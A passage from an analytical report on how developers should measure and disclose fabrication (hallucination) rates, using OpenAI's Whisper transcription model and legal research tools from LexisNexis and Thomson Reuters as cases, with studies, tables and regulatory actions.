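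In March 2023, six months after Whisper's release, *WhisperX* (2023) reported counts of inserted words and repeated five-word phrases for two of the collections OpenAI had used. *Distil-Whisper* (2023) reported similar counts for four sets of long recordings. These measures capture fabrication only indirectly, but they show that researchers could get useful figures from existing test sets.

A count of fabrications might even have helped OpenAI's case. Atwany and colleagues' grader flagged 12.9% of Whisper's AMI transcripts and 22.7% of those from a wav2vec 2.0 model, the older type of model that OpenAI used for comparison. But some of those flags may be for garbled words, and the WhisperX researchers found wav2vec 2.0 far less prone to repetition than Whisper, so neither result settles which model produces more fabrications.

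### Recordings without speech

Word error rate can't be used on silence at all. Its formula divides by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) therefore uses a simpler measure:

fabrication rate on non-speech = clips that produced any text / all clips.

OpenAI trained Whisper partly on segments in which nobody spoke. It could have held some back for a test, and the fabrications would have been hard to miss. Zolkepli found that large-v2, with the retries switched off, produced words for 85.7% of clips of quiet room noise, 98.7% of music clips and 98.8% of clips of other sounds. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) reports rates of 63.1% to 95.2% for large-v3 on several collections of noise, using a definition based on the thresholds in OpenAI's rule for detecting silence.

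A developer could still choose clips that make its model look good. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* cut or joined 200 sounds to different lengths and ran them through Whisper large-v3.

| Length of clip | Clips without speech that produced text |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 52.1% |
| 10 seconds | 11.6% |
| 20 seconds | 27.4% |
| 30 seconds | 62.3% |

A company that tested only 10-second clips could report a fabrication rate less than a fifth of the rate for 30-second clips. The rule would have to set the clip lengths and kinds of sound in advance, or require results for several of each.

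The same researchers ran a test closer to ordinary use. They took 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly and added other sounds before the speech, after it, or both. They detected a loop or a stock invented phrase in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds, and 44.5% with 30 seconds. OpenAI could have run this experiment in 2022, since it needed only good recordings and a library of noises.

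Neither kind of test shows how often fabrications occur in real use, because users differ in how much silence they record. But a hospital that saw the results would have known to cut silent stretches from recordings before transcribing them.

### A qualified version of the claim

OpenAI announced that Whisper "approaches human level robustness and accuracy on English speech recognition". Under all eight rules, the claim might have read as follows. Brackets name the rule that requires each addition.

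> On 25 recordings of broadcasts, calls and meetings (*source of cases*), Whisper got about as many words wrong as professional transcribers. It also invented text (*separate fabrication count*) in at least one of two runs on about 1.4% of sentence-length clips (*rate per unit*) from interviews recorded in the United States (*source of cases*), with a 95% interval of 1.2% to 1.6% (*interval*). The rate was 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for other speakers (*speaker groups*). Whisper wrote words for 36 of 42 clips of room noise (*silent input*). OpenAI has not tested it on medical consultations or court hearings (*setting of use*) and advises against using it for high-stakes decisions (*intended use*). OpenAI expects a similar rate among customers of its paid service and will publish the actual rate within a year (*checked forecast*).

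OpenAI couldn't have printed these figures in 2022 and would have had to use its own counts. The interview rates come from Koenecke and colleagues, who tested the paid service in 2023 and think they undercounted. The room-noise result is Zolkepli's and applies to large-v2. The interval is slightly too narrow because it treats clips from the same speaker as independent.

Most people read only the headline, so the short version matters more than the long one. "Whisper invents text in about one in 70 short clips" would fit in an announcement, and it would have been more useful to a hospital than the rest of the paragraph.

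Users who transcribe whole conversations need to know what share of transcripts contain an invented sentence. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), four of 16 transcripts of whole conversations did. That is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 7% to 52%. In one of the four, a woman described her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence about "my wife, whom I loved so much".

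### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

Whisper is one case, and the rules were chosen with its faults in mind, so a different product would test them more fairly.

In 2023 two lawyers filed a brief in a New York court that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up, and a judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Legal publishers then offered AI tools that were supposed to avoid this. These tools use retrieval, in which the software searches a database of real legal documents and a language model writes an answer based on what it finds. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked legal citations, and Thomson Reuters said its tool avoided hallucinations by relying on content from its Westlaw database.

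Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested these claims in *Hallucination-Free?*. They registered their plan in advance and wrote 202 questions of four kinds: general legal research, questions about a particular jurisdiction or time, simple factual recall, and questions based on a false premise. They marked the answers by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Refusals and answers without a supporting source counted as incomplete.

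| | Hallucinated (95% interval) | Accurate | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 17% (12% to 22%) | 65% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 33% (27% to 40%) | 42% | 44% |

The intervals and the last column are calculated from the published percentages. GPT-4, which had no legal database to search, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, so retrieval did reduce hallucinations.

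A third tool, Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters, hallucinated on 17% of the questions, the same rate as Lexis+ AI. But it gave incomplete answers to more than 60% of the questions, so more than 40% of its complete answers were hallucinated, about twice the share for Lexis+ AI.

The companies' replies show how a simple count of fabrications can miss errors. LexisNexis said it had promised real linked citations, not perfect answers. By that definition, an answer that cites a real case can count as free of hallucination even if the case contradicts it. The company's claim and the 17% hallucination rate could therefore both be true, and a buyer would need to see the definition of hallucination to understand either.

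Thomson Reuters replied that its own tests had found about 90% accuracy on the kinds of questions customers ask, and that the study included kinds they rarely ask. This argument about spectrum is fair, because Magesh and colleagues included false premises on purpose and their 202 questions weren't a sample of real searches. But the company didn't publish its questions or its marking, so nobody outside could check the 90% figure. An error rate of one in ten is also hard to reconcile with a promise to avoid hallucinations.

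Outside testing also depended on access. Thomson Reuters at first refused to let the researchers use the Westlaw tool, so the first version of their paper covered only Ask Practical Law AI. The company gave them access after that version came out, and they found that the Westlaw tool had the higher hallucination rate. Anyone could download Whisper, so outsiders didn't need OpenAI's permission to test it.

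For these products, the rule that works is to report the number of fabrications with a printed definition, the share of incomplete answers, and a description of the questions. Testing in the setting of use would also have been much easier than for Whisper, because both companies had run legal search services for decades and could have randomly sampled customers' questions with permission. False-premise questions serve the same purpose as silent clips for a speech recogniser, since the right response is to say that there is nothing to find.

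Later results are better, though they don't retest the same claim. In an October 2025 report by Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, three legal research tools and ChatGPT scored between 74% and 78% overall, compared with 69% for lawyers working without AI. Neither LexisNexis nor Thomson Reuters took part, and the overall score combines several qualities, so it isn't a fabrication rate. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 127 law students. Those who used Vincent AI, a legal tool with retrieval, produced about as many hallucinations as those who used no AI, while those who used OpenAI's o1-preview produced more. The comparison with people is useful because lawyers working alone also cite cases that don't support their claims. The products have changed a lot since 2024, so the earlier figures of 17% and 33% shouldn't be treated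 as current.

### Hindsight and cost

Anyone choosing reporting rules today knows what went wrong with Whisper, but in 2022 OpenAI had many possible faults to consider and couldn't have studied them all equally.

This objection is weaker because Radford and colleagues described the fault in their own paper. A general rule could require developers who name a fault in their limitations section to report how often they saw it and in how many outputs, which takes no foresight. For Whisper, this would have meant counts of repeated phrases, dropped words and complete hallucinations.

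The omission looks more serious in hindsight. Koenecke and colleagues note that earlier research on speech recognition had treated hallucination as a way to study errors, not as a concern in its own right. In 2022 a reasonable engineer could have seen it as a curiosity. The general rule also would not expose faults nobody has noticed yet.

Cost is a weaker objection for a company like OpenAI. A thousand ten-second clips last 2.8 hours, so two people who each played every clip twice would listen for about 11 hours in total. Barański and colleagues' project was much larger, with ten paid annotators. The two people who marked each clip usually agreed, so the task can be done reliably. Annotators still won't be able to judge some clips, as about 14% of the examples in that project were inaudible.

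Other methods take less work and can serve as a first check. *Anatomy of Industrial Scale Multilingual ASR* (2024), from the speech recognition company AssemblyAI, defines a fabrication rate as the number of long runs of inserted or substituted words per hour of audio. A program can compute this from the transcripts developers already use for word error rate. The rate also includes runs of ordinary mishearing, so someone would have to listen to a sample of the runs to learn how many were invented.

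The burden would be heavier for a student who posts a model online. It seems reasonable to ask more of developers who make large claims or have many users, and to let others write "not measured" so that readers at least know what wasn't tested.

### Changes after release

OpenAI let anyone download Whisper and run it with other software, so a rate measured by OpenAI would not have applied to every product built on it. The added software can change the rate greatly. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* padded good speech with other sounds and detected loops or stock phrases in 21.3% of transcripts. Processing the recordings beforehand with SileroVAD, a program that keeps only the parts with a voice, cut that figure to 0.2% and the word error rate from 104.8% to 8.0%.

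Settings alone can also affect the number of fabrications. *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound* (2025) counts words that Whisper adds after a recording has ended. There were none in its main trial, which used a silence setting that Whisper's software didn't have in 2022. But a company that runs the model without OpenAI's retries can get more fabrications than OpenAI did.

This is a good reason to print the settings next to the rate, and ideally to give the rate both with and without the safeguards. The rate is still worth printing, because a supplier who knows the original rate can tell whether its own changes have helped. A voice detector, for example, would probably help little with the earnings calls, because Barański and colleagues left out clips with no speech.

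The company that sells the finished product should also measure its fabrication rate again. Nabla had modified Whisper, so only Nabla could have given hospitals the rate for the tool they were buying.

### Exposing a rate and preventing harm

OpenAI's model card warned that Whisper could invent text and advised against high-risk uses, but companies built medical products on it anyway. If they ignored that warning, they might also have ignored a published fabrication rate.

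With a published fabrication rate, buyers can compare two products, estimate how many errors to expect in a week, and decide whether checking every transcript is worth the cost. They can't do any of this with a warning that transcripts "may include texts that are not actually spoken". But there is no direct evidence that publishing the rate would have changed what hospitals bought, and some probably would have accepted 1.4% in return for less typing. Koenecke and colleagues leave open whether users should accept a system that is accurate on average but has a 1% chance of a potentially harmful fabrication.

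Disclosure also doesn't reach everyone. Nabla told the Associated Press that it already knew Whisper could fabricate, so a published rate might have taught it little. The doctors and patients who relied on the notes had less information and are less likely to read a model card. To reach them, the rate would have to appear in the contract or on the screen.

A doctor who knows the exact fabrication rate still can't tell which sentence is invented, so preventing harm takes other measures, such as cutting silence before transcription, keeping the audio so that someone can check a doubtful line, and marking passages where the model was unsure. A published rate makes it easier for hospitals to demand these measures and to see whether they work.

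### Who could require disclosure

Journals, conferences and hosting platforms could act fastest. A conference could require authors who name a fault to say how often it occurred. Hugging Face could add a field to its model cards for the fabrication rate, the unit it is measured in and the number of outputs checked. Neither could easily verify what was reported, and a company can announce a product without going through either.

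Buyers have more leverage over a finished product. A large hospital group can refuse to sign until the supplier provides a rate measured on consultations, or it can test the tool on its own recordings first. A small clinic can't do either, but it would benefit if suppliers had to produce the figures for larger customers.

**Consumer protection authorities** can act against claims that a company can't support. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which had advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing found 53% accuracy on general text and that the company had built the model for academic writing. Workado, too, had presented accuracy on one mix of inputs as accuracy on all of them. The settlement requires it to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claim.

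In 2024 the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. The company had advertised a severe hallucination rate below 1 in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing, but agreed to explain what the measure means and how it was calculated if it advertises such a figure. By the rule of three, a company would need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe hallucinations to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

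These laws work against false or unsupported statements but are less useful against omissions. OpenAI had evidence on word errors to support its claim about Whisper, and it disclosed the fault in its paper and model card, so a regulator would have struggled to call the claim deceptive.

**Product regulators and legislators** can require a company to report a figure even when it makes no claim. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to state accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. But a transcription tool isn't automatically high-risk, and a supplier could satisfy a general accuracy requirement with a word error rate. A law aimed at fabrication would have to name it as a separate outcome and require suppliers to define it, state the unit they measure it in, and report how many outputs they checked and what kind of recordings those came from.
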